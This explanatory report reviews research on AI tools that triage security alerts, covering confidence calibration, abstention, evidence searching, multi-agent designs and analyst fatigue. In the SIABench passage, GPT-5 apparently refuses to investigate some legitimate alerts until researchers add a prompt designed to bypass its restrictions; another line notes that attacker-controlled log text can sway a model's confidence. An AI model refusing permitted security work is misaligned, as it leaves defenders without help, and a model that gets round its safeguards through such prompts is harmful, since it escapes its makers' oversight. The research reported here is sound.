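Li shows why limiting the chance of a harmful automated decision is not enough. That chance is the share of cases on which the system acts, multiplied by its error rate on those cases. A system that never acts therefore meets any limit, and one that acts on 5% of cases can be wrong every time and still meet a limit of 5%. Li therefore also requires a minimum share of automated decisions. In tests with six LLMs, three intrusion datasets and four error limits, the measured error stayed within the limit in 90.3% of combinations, and on average the system handled 83.4% of cases correctly without a person. All the cases were known attacks to be sorted into four techniques, so the results do not show how well the system would separate attacks from harmless alerts.

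The guarantee is also only an average over all the sets of past attacks a center might have collected. With any one set of 199, the true miss rate will usually be between 3% and 8%. With 99 past attacks and a limit of 1%, the true miss rate has about a 14% chance of exceeding 2%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method gives a stronger guarantee because it picks a threshold that meets the target with a chosen probability, which was 99.9% in their experiments. If a center applies this method to the miss rate and wants to be 95% sure of missing at most 1% of attacks, it needs 299 past attacks and can close only alerts that score below all of them.

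Conformal methods do not necessarily make better decisions than ordinary thresholds. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) compared them on passport-style photographs, where the system could accept a photo, flag it or ask for a retake. The conformal method wrongly flagged 3.9% of good photos and asked for retakes in 10.4% of cases. A version of Chow's rule tuned on the same calibration data wrongly flagged 2.7% and asked for retakes in 9.6%, and a rule that weighted errors unequally did better still. The advantage of the conformal method is its guarantee, which holds only if the assumption behind it does.

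### When new attacks differ from old ones

That assumption, called exchangeability, is that the new attack alert and the old ones could have arrived in any order with equal probability. Alerts from the same intrusion violate it. At the Illinois center, a single incident produced nearly all the alerts linked to successful attacks, so a threshold set on them would mostly reflect how the tool scores alerts from that incident. Counting intrusions instead of alerts would be sounder, but the center had only 11 successful attacks in five years, and collecting 99 at that rate would take 45 years. Staged attacks or incidents from other organizations could provide more examples, although both may look different from the center's next real attack.

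The calibration set also includes only past attacks that somebody noticed. If quiet intrusions tend to get low scores and go undetected, they are missing from the set, and the threshold ends up too high. A tool that closes low-scoring alerts that nobody has read makes this worse over time, unless people audit some of the closures.

If new software triggers many more harmless alerts, the limit on missed attacks still holds because it depends only on how attacks score, but analysts may get many more escalations. Calibrated probabilities, however, become inaccurate as soon as the base rate of attacks among alerts changes. If the organization replaces a sensor or changes what it logs, attacks may score differently too, in which case the limit no longer holds.

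Attackers deliberately change their methods, a problem that malware researchers met early. Transcend (2017) measured how well a new program fitted known examples of the class a malware classifier had assigned it, and rejected the classification if the fit was poor. Its successor, Transcendent (2022), gave the method a firmer theoretical basis and reduced the computation it required. Some newer intrusion detectors reject cases in a similar way. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) describes one that lists every plausible label for a piece of network traffic and escalates to an analyst unless the list contains exactly one. An empty list means that the traffic resembles none of the known classes.

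Such methods help only if a new attack looks unfamiliar to the tool. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested what happens when it looks harmless instead. They inserted known attacks from seven families into real web requests, then removed one family at a time from everything used to train the detectors and set their thresholds. Each detector could escalate at most 5% of harmless requests. In one family, path traversal, a request tries to reach files outside the website's own folder. When this family was removed, a detector built on the language model ModernBERT gave 37% to 60% of its attacks a less than 5% probability of being an attack, over ten training runs. The detector escalated only 50% to 81% of them, compared with nearly all when its training data included path traversal. Correcting the probabilities using the known families did not solve the problem.

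Two commercial models, Jev and Clef, did much better. Released in September and October 2026, they read a request and return a probability without any training on the customer's data. Within the same 5% budget, both escalated at least 97.6% of every family. Their makers have not disclosed the training data, which may well include these public attacks. A small check on exploits published after each model's release was encouraging, as Jev escalated all nine and Clef four of five. But Jev also escalated 37% of harmless copies of recent exploit requests, in which ordinary values replaced the attack, so it was reacting partly to the general form of a request. These tests used web requests, which are simpler than most alerts, but they show that a detector can be most confident on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

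Logs also contain text that attackers can influence, such as file names and web addresses, so a model that reads them may base its confidence partly on an attacker's words.

### Confidence scores from language models

A developer can estimate the confidence of an LLM that triages alerts by asking it for a number, reading the probabilities it assigned to the words of its verdict, or running it several times and counting how often the verdicts agree. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), word probabilities are cheap where the provider makes them available, but may be less reliable for recent reasoning models. Repeated runs work with any model but multiply the cost.

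The best confidence signal depends on the model and on what the score is for. *Referential Uncertainty* reviews earlier work which found that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than word probabilities, particularly on multiple-choice questions. In small models, stated confidence is nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their word probabilities separates correct from incorrect answers much better than their stated confidence does.

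Agreement between runs is a poor sign of correctness when the model makes the same mistake each time. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on simulated attacks in which a majority vote over three investigations still dismissed 54.2% of attack-related alerts. Training can improve calibration, though by a smaller proportion on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a method that takes the majority answer and averages the confidence stated with it. Calibration training cut the method's error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those in the training data, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on others, still slightly above the original error on familiar questions.

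The large test most similar to alert triage comes from medicine. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 AI agents 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each question, the agent had to search the record, apply a clinical standard and return a verdict with a percentage for its confidence. Correct verdicts came with higher confidence than wrong ones between 56% and 71% of the time, depending on the agent, where chance is 50%. If Claude Opus 5, one of the three most accurate agents, had abstained on the half of cases it was least confident about, its selective risk (the error rate on the cases it still answered) would have fallen only from 24.3% to 16.9%.

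More accurate agents were no better at distinguishing their errors from their correct answers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Assuming human reviewers are right 90% of the time, GPT-5.4 had to pass 39.2% of cases to a person to reach 76% reliability, while Sonnet 5 had to pass only 29.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no threshold met the researchers' selection target except sending every case to a person. Such coarse values are a serious obstacle in a SOC, because a model that states confidence in whole percentage points can't express a threshold of 0.0625%.

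An agent's confidence can also shift from too low to too high as it works through a task. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) asked agents after every step how likely they were to succeed in the end. On questions that required several searches, Qwen2.5-32B was too pessimistic by 17 percentage points after the first step and too optimistic by 32 points after the sixth. Correcting the stated confidence with isotonic regression reduced the average error from 12.5 to 2.8 points but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step. In a simulated household with up to 50 steps, a formula that used only the number of steps taken predicted success better than Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence did. Triage agents may therefore need separate confidence corrections for long investigations and quick verdicts.

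There is less evidence on security data. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested three LLMs on 350 reports about attackers and their methods. The models were inconsistent and overconfident, and neither worked examples nor extra training fully fixed this. Reading reports is a different task from judging alerts, and newer models may do better. Still, a vendor who relies on a model's stated confidence should be able to show that it is reliable on alerts.

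### Whether models abstain when they should

A tool can also let the model choose an explicit verdict such as "Inconclusive". *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 LLMs on more than 35,000 questions without a proper answer. Some were ordinary mathematics and science problems with the information needed to solve them deleted, much as an expired log removes the evidence for an alert. Larger models were hardly better at declining than small ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning lowered the share of correct abstentions by 24% on average. Models with this training often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. A carefully written instruction helped somewhat. The models tested, including GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so the figures may not apply to current products.

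Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that models can also make the opposite error, abstaining when they could have answered. They gave three smaller models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, logic problems with the answers "true" and "false", and then added "Unknown" as a third option. Every problem had a definite answer, yet the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Adding an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect. On multiple-choice questions with four answers, the extra option made little difference. Triage resembles the true-or-false case, so adding "Inconclusive" to a two-verdict tool might send analysts many alerts that the tool could have judged.

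Ling and colleagues treat these abstentions as a bias because the models got about 66% of the same problems right when they could not abstain. But guessing would get 50% right. A triage tool that is wrong on a third of such alerts should usually pass them to a person, given the harm a missed attack can do. Frequent abstention is a problem mainly when it fills the queue with alerts the tool would almost always have judged correctly.

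A center can test for both errors with alerts its analysts have already resolved. It can run the tool on each alert with the full logs, then again after deleting the records that settled the case. A reliable tool should reach a verdict on most alerts when it has the full logs and switch to "Inconclusive" when those records are deleted.

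## Gathering more evidence before deciding

A tool that is unsure about the sign-in alert can search for more evidence before closing or escalating it. Searching is worthwhile only if the result could change that decision and the expected benefit outweighs the time and resources the search takes.

### What a search is worth

In the earlier cost example, a review costs $25 and prevents an average loss of $40,000 if the activity is an attack, so the tool should escalate when the probability of an attack is above 0.0625%. Suppose the tool estimates a 0.05% probability that the sign-in alert is an attack. Without more evidence, it should close the alert, which leaves an expected loss of $20 (0.0005 × $40,000) that a review could have prevented.

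Suppose also that the tool can check whether the account has just created a mail-forwarding rule, and that it finds one in 70% of attacks and 5% of harmless cases. A hit, which happens about 5% of the time, raises the probability of an attack to 0.70%, and the tool escalates. These reviews cost an average of $1.26 per alert, counting all alerts of this kind. An empty result lowers the probability to about 0.016%, and the tool closes the alert. The 30% of attacks the search misses add an average of $6.00 per alert. The total is $7.26, compared with $20 without the search, so the search saves about $12.70 per alert before subtracting its own cost.

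An LLM agent's searches are cheap by comparison. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, described below, a whole investigation with about four searches cost $0.109 in model fees.

The same search doesn't help the tool decide about alerts that are far from the threshold. If an alert starts at 2%, an empty result lowers the probability only to 0.64%, and the alert should go to an analyst either way. With these hit rates, the search can change the decision only for alerts that start between about 0.0045% and 0.2%. Outside that range, it may still save the analyst some work.

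A useful search must also help distinguish between the remaining explanations. *HESP* (2026) gives the example of a sudden rise in failed logins and web errors. The cause could be an attacker trying stolen passwords, an attacker probing the database, an authorized scan, a misclassified health check or an administration page exposed to the public network. A threat-intelligence lookup is slow and may label the main source address malicious, which would fit three of the five causes. Checking the administration page's configuration is quick and immediately confirms or rules out one cause, but an investigator will only do it if they have thought of that cause.

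Searching also takes time, and delay costs more when an attack is likely. If ten more minutes added 10% to a $50,000 loss, the delay would cost an expected $2.50 at a 0.05% probability of attack and $2,500 at 50%. At 50%, the tool should escalate first and keep searching while the analyst reads the alert.

### Empty results and missing logs

The probability falls to 0.016% only if the email service was recording rule changes at the time. If it wasn't, the search would find nothing whether or not there was an attack, and the probability should stay at 0.05%.

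Often the tool can't confirm that the source was recording. If r is the chance that it was, an empty result has a probability of 1 − 0.7r in an attack and 1 − 0.05r otherwise. Suppose an alert starts with a 0.1% probability of being an attack, which is high enough to escalate. If r is 1, an empty result lowers the probability to 0.032%, and the tool can close the alert. If r is 0.5, the probability falls only to 0.067%, and the alert should still go to an analyst.

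Logs can be missing because they have expired or because nobody installed a sensor. A search can also miss logs that exist. A SIEM usually runs each source's logs through a parser, a program that extracts fixed fields for searching. If a product changes its log format, searches on the affected fields can miss records until the parser is updated. According to *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), Google's security platform has about 1,000 active parsers and ships more than 200 parser updates a month.

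*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) argues that monitoring data for AI agents should include explicit coverage information, so that an agent can tell a quiet system from one that is unmonitored or whose data was lost. Without this information, a tool can roughly check coverage by searching for any record from the same source in the same period. If a normally busy mail server has none, the tool should treat the log as missing.

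Even with complete logs, an agent may miss evidence. *APTInvestBench* (2026) gave agents 370 cases built from 56 reconstructed attacks, with seven levels of logging. On average, the agents found sufficient evidence for only 44.3% of the attacker actions that the available logs could support, and the records they cited supported only 25.0%. Much of the evidence that seems to be missing may therefore already be in the logs.

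### When to stop searching

Sequential testing is the branch of statistics that deals with evidence arriving one piece at a time. Its classic method, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, multiplies together a ratio for each new observation:

Λ = product of P(observation | attack) / P(observation | harmless)

The test stops and classifies the activity as an attack if Λ rises above an upper limit, or as harmless if Λ falls below a lower limit. Otherwise, it takes another observation. For a target false alarm rate α and miss rate β, the limits are approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α).

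*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applied this to computers that scan a network for vulnerable machines. Scanners guess addresses, so their connection attempts fail more often than those of ordinary users. Suppose 80% of a scanner's attempts fail and 20% of an ordinary user's do. Each failure then multiplies Λ by 4 and each success divides it by 4. With both error rates set at 1%, the upper limit is 99, which Λ exceeds after four failures in a row. In real traffic, the method needed four or five attempts.

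Wald's limits depend on target error rates and ignore both the base rate and the costs. A triage tool can instead start from the alert's current probability, update it after each search, and stop when another search would cost more than it is worth. If every search in the sign-in example has the same hit rates and all come back empty, the value of continuing falls quickly:

| Empty searches so far | Probability of an attack | Value of one more search |
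|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | $12.74 |
| 1 | 0.016% | $3.17 |
| 2 | 0.005% | $0.15 |
| 3 | 0.0016% | $0 |

After three empty results, a single hit could no longer lift the alert above the threshold, but two hits could. Running a fourth search, and a fifth if the fourth returns a hit, is therefore still worth about $0.25. A tool that calculates the value of only the next search can stop slightly too early.

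The table also assumes that the searches fail independently. Three searches of the same incomplete log are likely to miss the same evidence, so the probability should fall much less than the table shows.

### Choosing which alert to investigate

Investigating one alert can also change what the others mean. If an analyst confirms that an intruder made the sign-in, a later file download from the same account becomes far more suspicious. Kim and Dán built a model based on this idea in *Dynamic Alert Prioritization for Real-time Situational Awareness*. The model keeps a probability for each stage an attacker might have reached, updates these probabilities as alerts arrive, and picks one alert at a time for an analyst to investigate.

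One of Kim and Dán's two policies picks the alert whose chance of being real is closest to 50%. The other picks the alert whose investigation should most reduce uncertainty about the attacker's progress. They compared these with a policy that always picks the alert type with the fewest false alarms, which is close to what analysts tend to do. In simulations, the new policies reduced the error in the estimated attack stage by up to 50% compared with such baselines. A reliable alert can be uninformative if it concerns a step that the attacker could not have reached yet.

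In *Human-in-the-loop Cyber Intrusion Detection Using Active Learning*, Kim, Dán and Zhu combined this idea with a sequential test that declares an attack once the evidence is strong enough. They simulated a denial-of-service attack with nine alert types and one investigation every 20 minutes. When analysts made no mistakes, the best policy detected the attack up to 79% sooner than picking the alert type with the fewest false alarms. When analysts were wrong 40% of the time, the gain shrank to 16% in the same scenario. When the attacker was harder to see and analysts made many errors, investigating alerts at random could take longer to detect the attack than investigating none, because analysts confirmed so many false alerts.

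These results come entirely from simulations in which the defender knows the possible attack paths and roughly how often each step raises an alert. Few centers know this, and real attackers can change their route. The principle is still useful for an AI tool, which should search where the answer is uncertain and would change what happens next.

### How LLM agents search

LLM agents usually choose searches without calculating any of these values. To test how well they choose, Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, which replays recorded logs from a multi-stage attack through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The test set covers four days and has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related. An agent receives one alert and has to search the SIEM for anything else it needs before escalating or closing the alert.

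Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organizing an agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the same search tools:

| Approach | Method | Most tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 5 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 15 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own verdict | 7 |
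| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 10 |

Every approach missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts, and the simplest, Direct-Prompt, missed the fewest. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and missed 70.2%. Self-Consistency sent the fewest alerts to analysts, 8.5%, but only because it closed more than half of the attack-related alerts.

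The agents often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. When none of its searches returned a record, ReAct closed 98.6% of attack-related alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of attack-related alerts after finding no records, and Direct-Prompt closed 80%. Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 missed attacks came from investigations that found no records.

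The habit of closing alerts after finding no records is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. Agents that found nothing correctly closed 937 harmless alerts, so closing was right about 82% of the time. The alerts themselves may explain part of the pattern, since an attack that leaves few traces is harder to recognize however the agent searches. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct performed similarly on the 120 attack alerts where both found records, catching 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct ended up with no records much more often, which helps explain why its extra searching did not improve its results.

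Self-review made verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 of its verdicts, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had found no new record and only reinterpreted what it already had. It mostly turned closures into escalations, which wastes analysts' time. Chain-of-Verification mostly turned escalations into closures, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67.

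The agents also did not search harder before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though a closed alert may never be reviewed again. Four of the five agents had found fewer records when they closed an alert than when they escalated one.

The evidence was usually available, because 199 of the 225 attacks were caught by at least one of the five approaches. A center could run all five and escalate any alert that at least one of them flagged. This would cut the miss rate to 11.6% but send 27% of alerts to analysts.

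### AIDA: a proposal, a challenge and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides an investigation among three LLM agents and a conventional program that runs the searches. They share a ledger, a record to which they can add entries but whose existing entries they cannot change. An investigation goes as follows:

1. The Strategist chooses searches, up to five per round. The program enters each result in the ledger and marks whether the search found records, found nothing or failed to run.
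2. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict, with a confidence score and the ledger entries that support it. If it has used all five searches, it must propose a verdict from what it has.
3. The Adversary checks the proposal against the ledger without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that a specific piece of evidence is missing.
4. The Judge weighs the proposal and the objection. It either gives a final verdict or orders another round and names the evidence to look for. After three rounds it must decide.

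The Judge applies stricter rules for closing an alert than for escalating one. It requires concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate. To close an alert, it requires either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing, and an empty search is not enough by itself.

In one example, an email account had seven logins within three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist proposed with 95% confidence that this was an attack because the logins seemed too frequent for a person. The Adversary objected that the ledger showed no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

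On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA had a miss rate of 3.1% and an escalation rate of 18.4%, close to the 18.0% of alerts that were attack-related. It made about twice as many tool calls before closing an alert as before escalating one. It caught 23 of the 26 attacks that all five earlier approaches had missed. An investigation took 12.7 seconds on average.

The debate explains less of this improvement than the design suggests. With GPT-4.1, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, always correctly, and every time it closed a harmless alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate. It never rescued an attack that the Strategist wanted to close. Tests on 300 of the alerts, with some roles removed, show the same pattern:

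| Roles used | Missed attacks (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The Judge's clearest benefit was fewer false alarms, since without it the Adversary made the final decision and escalated too often. The Adversary's own contribution was too small to distinguish from chance.

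The Strategist's instructions are a likely reason for its success. They state that closing an alert is the riskier decision, that the Strategist should try other searches when one returns nothing, and that the alert text may be the only evidence available for a scan. No test separates the effect of these instructions from the effects of the ledger and the search procedure. A center could try similar instructions in one simple agent before paying for three agents.

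### How far the results reach

ALERT-BENCH is also an easier test than its size suggests, because a tool can score well by treating web-server errors as likely attacks, without investigating much. Of the 225 attack-related alerts, 220 come from two kinds of web scanning, and two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of attacks with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. The filter would be unreliable in a working SOC, where faulty links and broken software cause the same errors.

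Of the five other attack alerts, AIDA missed all three that recorded scans for network services and one of the two in which the attacker gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but alerts from the later stages of an attack matter most. Many SOCs would treat a web scan as a failed attempt that needs no response, so the cost of missing one may be far below the $50,000 in the worked example.

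Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on a second scenario, with more varied attacks and 337 alerts, about 6% of them attack-related. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, with two false alarms. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan. The search returned only the original alert, and all three agents treated that alert as the complete evidence. Both scenarios come from the same family of datasets, and attacks are much more common in them than in most queues. If one alert in 1,000 were an attack and AIDA kept the error rates from its main test, only about 8% of its escalations would be real attacks.

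AIDA's ability to order more searches remains almost untested, because every GPT-4.1 investigation ended in the first round. Among the open models that Tsegai and colleagues tried, GPT-OSS 120B used extra rounds more often and corrected seven wrong proposals without making any correct ones wrong. For the small Llama 3.1 8B, extra rounds corrected 18 verdicts but made 33 correct ones wrong. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and newer models may search better with or without AIDA's structure.

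AIDA also has no way to return "undetermined". If important evidence is still missing after three rounds, the Judge must choose between attack and harmless. Its prompt instructs it to report a confidence below 0.5 if more evidence would have been preferable, but low confidence does not change the verdict. A center using this design should mark such alerts as unresolved and send them to a person, whatever the verdict.

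### Agents that may remain uncertain

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested a simpler workflow that does allow uncertainty. One LLM call chooses from a short list of prepared database queries and adds a keyword search of the other logs. A second call summarizes the results. A third returns "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or requests one more round of searching.

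The test used two 30-minute sets of logs from the same web server, one recorded during an attack and one from a quiet period, and an invented alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour". Four models investigated each set 100 times. Given only the alert and a statistical overview of the logs, no model ever identified the attack. With the workflow, the models identified it in 81% to 100% of runs and called it benign in at most 4%.

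According to the paper's text, the models called the attack benign when run without the workflow, but the table of verdicts shows that GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku nearly always answered "uncertain". This difference matters for triage because an alert labeled uncertain can still reach an analyst, whereas one labeled benign is closed.

Uncertainty can also remove the benefit of the tool. On the quiet period, GPT-5-mini asked for a second round in 98 of 100 runs and still answered "uncertain" every time, so more searching did not reliably lead to a decision. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* points out that such answers would send every false alarm to a person. Qwen3:30B never asked for a second round and correctly answered "benign" in 85% of runs. Repeating the same two cases shows how consistent the models are, but not how often they would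 miss other attacks.

Agents do much better when someone has already picked out the relevant evidence. The SIABench test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) supplies a recording of network traffic with each of 135 alerts, 55 real and 80 false. GPT-5 missed three of the real alerts and wrongly flagged none of the false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one and wrongly flagged seven. The older GPT-4o-mini missed eight and wrongly flagged 34.

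These miss rates of 2% to 15% are far below the 40% or more in ALERT-BENCH. The supplied recordings probably explain part of the difference, but the models and attacks differ too, so it's unclear how much. With only 55 real alerts, one miss could still mean a true miss rate of nearly 10%. GPT-5 also triggered policy-violation errors until Jajodia and colleagues added a prompt designed to bypass its restrictions. A SOC therefore needs to send an alert to a person if the model refuses to investigate it.

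### When to ask a person for context

Some alerts stay ambiguous however well the tool searches the logs, because legitimate and malicious activity can look the same in them. For example, an administrator who copies a database during approved maintenance may leave the same records as an intruder using that administrator's account. Tsegai and colleagues note that account roles, the purpose of a system, approved maintenance and change records could settle such cases, and that AIDA could read them through additional tools. If the organization keeps a reliable maintenance calendar, the tool should check it first. Otherwise, it should ask someone who knows about the maintenance.

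The same arithmetic applies to asking a question as to running a search. Suppose an alert has a 1% chance of being an attack, so the tool would normally escalate it, at a cost of $25. The tool can first ask the system's owner whether the activity was planned. The owner confirms 80% of harmless activity and, by mistake, 0.5% of attacks. A confirmation lowers the probability of an attack to 0.006%, so the tool can close the alert. Asking reduces the expected cost from $25 to about $7.20, excluding the owner's time, so the question is worth asking if that time costs less than about $17.80.

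If 5% of attacks received a false confirmation, the probability of an attack after a "yes" would be 0.063%, just above the escalation threshold. The tool would then escalate whatever the answer, so asking would be useless. This could happen if the tool emails the employee whose account the intruder controls, because the intruder can answer. The tool should use another channel, such as a phone call or the employee's manager, and ask about specific details. People are less likely to carelessly say yes to "Did you copy the customer database at 2 a.m.?" than to "Is this activity expected?"

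One answer can also settle many alerts. At the Illinois center, for example, the answer to a single question would have explained the undocumented scanner. The tool should save such an answer with the address, the activity it covers and an end date, because a permanent exemption for everything from that address would hide an intruder who later took over the scanner.

If nobody replies, the tool has little new evidence and should not treat the silence as confirmation. It should escalate the alert and include the unanswered question and the searches it has already run, so the analyst can start from there.

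## What large numbers of alerts do to analysts

An analyst who opens an escalated alert may already have read dozens of others that day. The chance d that they recognize a real attack may therefore depend on how many alerts the tool escalates and how many of them are harmless.

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and judgment among analysts who face many alerts that are mostly harmless. People use the term for at least four different problems. Analysts may have too little time for each alert. Their attention may fade during a shift, which psychologists call a vigilance decrement. They may overlook attacks simply because attacks are rare, even when they are rested and unhurried, which is called the prevalence effect. Or they may learn that a source is usually wrong and stop taking it seriously. Each problem predicts something different about a triage tool:

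| Problem | If the tool escalates more harmless alerts | If the tool closes the easy harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Less time per alert, or more alerts left unopened | Somewhat more time for the rest |
| Fading attention | A faster stream of alerts and more misses | A slower stream and fewer misses |
| Rare attacks | Attacks become rarer in the queue and easier to overlook | Attacks become more common in the queue and easier to spot |
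| Learned distrust | Analysts discount the tool's escalations | Analysts take its escalations more seriously |

Automatically closing easy alerts shrinks the queue by more than it reduces an analyst's work. Suppose an analyst has 480 minutes for 100 alerts, 80 of which are obviously harmless and take a minute each. That leaves 20 minutes for each of the other 20. If a tool closes the 80 easy alerts, the queue shrinks by 80%, but the time available for each remaining alert rises only from 20 to 24 minutes.

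A tool can also make attacks rarer in the queue by handling some of them itself. In the earlier example, about 10 of the 110 alerts escalated each day (9%) were attacks. If the tool contained the eight most obvious attacks on its own, analysts would see about two attacks among 102 alerts (2%), and those two would be the hardest to recognize.

### Fading attention

*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) tested the attention of 24 volunteers at a US Air Force laboratory. Each watched a scrolling list of network addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes and pressed a key when the newest entry matched one already on the screen. The list updated either 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of updates contained a match. Six volunteers worked under each of the four combinations of update rate and match rate.

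On average, the volunteers caught about 80% of matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last. The pace had a larger effect, as they caught 89% on the slow display and 66% on the fast one. Detection was also lower when matches were rare, at 72% compared with 83%. Volunteers with both a fast display and rare matches caught only 44% in the final ten minutes.

These numbers are rough because the groups were small. On the slow display with rare matches, detection fell from 96% to 75% between the third and fourth periods, but that was only about five more misses among 24 matches. The task also differs from triage, because an analyst can usually pause between alerts, and investigating a sign-in is less monotonous than comparing strings of digits. But a shift lasts about 12 times as long as the experiment.

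### Rare attacks

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) varied how rare attacks were in a simulated office job. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

According to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), all 33 participants were students. Each participant in the 1% group saw only three attacks, so the estimate for that group is based on very few emails. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size because it fits many earlier experiments on rare targets. But 1% is far above the 0.01% of alerts that Yang and colleagues linked to successful attacks, and nobody knows whether the logarithmic pattern holds at rates that low.

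Sawyer and Hancock use the term "prevalence paradox" for their finding that as automation blocks more attacks, people become worse at noticing the ones that get through. The paradox fits mail filters well, since they remove attacks and leave harmless mail. A triage tool that closes harmless alerts instead raises the share of real attacks in the queue. The paradox applies to triage mainly when the tool contains clear attacks itself, or when it escalates so cautiously that analysts hardly ever see a real attack.

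One possible remedy is to add staged attacks to the queue. Adding four to the 102 alerts in the example above would raise the share of attacks from 2% to nearly 6%, and analysts would have four more alerts to review. Kaspersky, which sells simulated phishing emails, recommends them for the same reason. The center could also use the results to estimate d.

### Sources that are usually wrong

Layman and Roden (2023) tested the effect of false alarms directly in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited 52 people at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, many through computing courses and mailing lists, and analyzed results from 51. Participants acted as junior analysts and judged 50 impossible-travel alerts similar to the sign-in alert in this report's running example. Each alert listed the two cities, the numbers of successful and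 failed logins, the type of internet provider, the time between logins and the likelihood that the user was on a VPN. A playbook explained how to weigh these details.

One group saw 25 real attacks and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 real attacks and 43 false alarms. Neither group knew how reliable the alerts were or received feedback during the task.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
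|---|---|---|
| Median share of attacks escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Mean share of attacks escalated | 78% | 69% |
| Median precision of escalations | 80% | 33% |
| Mean time per alert | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| Mean share of correct decisions | 75% | 76% |

The difference in attacks escalated was not statistically significant. A real drop is still possible, though, because the second group's mean was nine percentage points lower and each person in that group saw only seven attacks.

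Most of the fall in precision occurs because the second set has a higher proportion of false alarms, although Layman and Roden interpret it as a sign that more false alarms make analysts less accurate. Someone who escalates 83% of attacks and 21% of false alarms in both sets has a precision of 80% on the first and about 39% on the second. The two groups also made nearly equal shares of correct decisions, which suggests that the second group judged about as well as the first.

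The slowdown is harder to explain away. An analyst who takes 21.4 seconds per alert instead of 15.6 gets through 27% fewer alerts in the same time. Layman and Roden suggest that people who saw few real attacks took longer to learn what one looks like. They cite an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which participants later caught more attacks, with fewer false alarms, if 52% of their training alerts were real than if 12% were.

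The experiment provides less evidence about learned distrust, because participants could judge the source's reliability only by comparing its alerts with the playbook. Layman and Roden review studies of other alarm systems that tested distrust more directly. Operators who were told that a system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time followed its alarms at about the same rate. When they had no information to check an alarm against, they tended to obey every alarm or ignore every one. A triage tool should therefore include checkable evidence with each escalation, particularly if many of the alerts it escalates turn out to be harmless.

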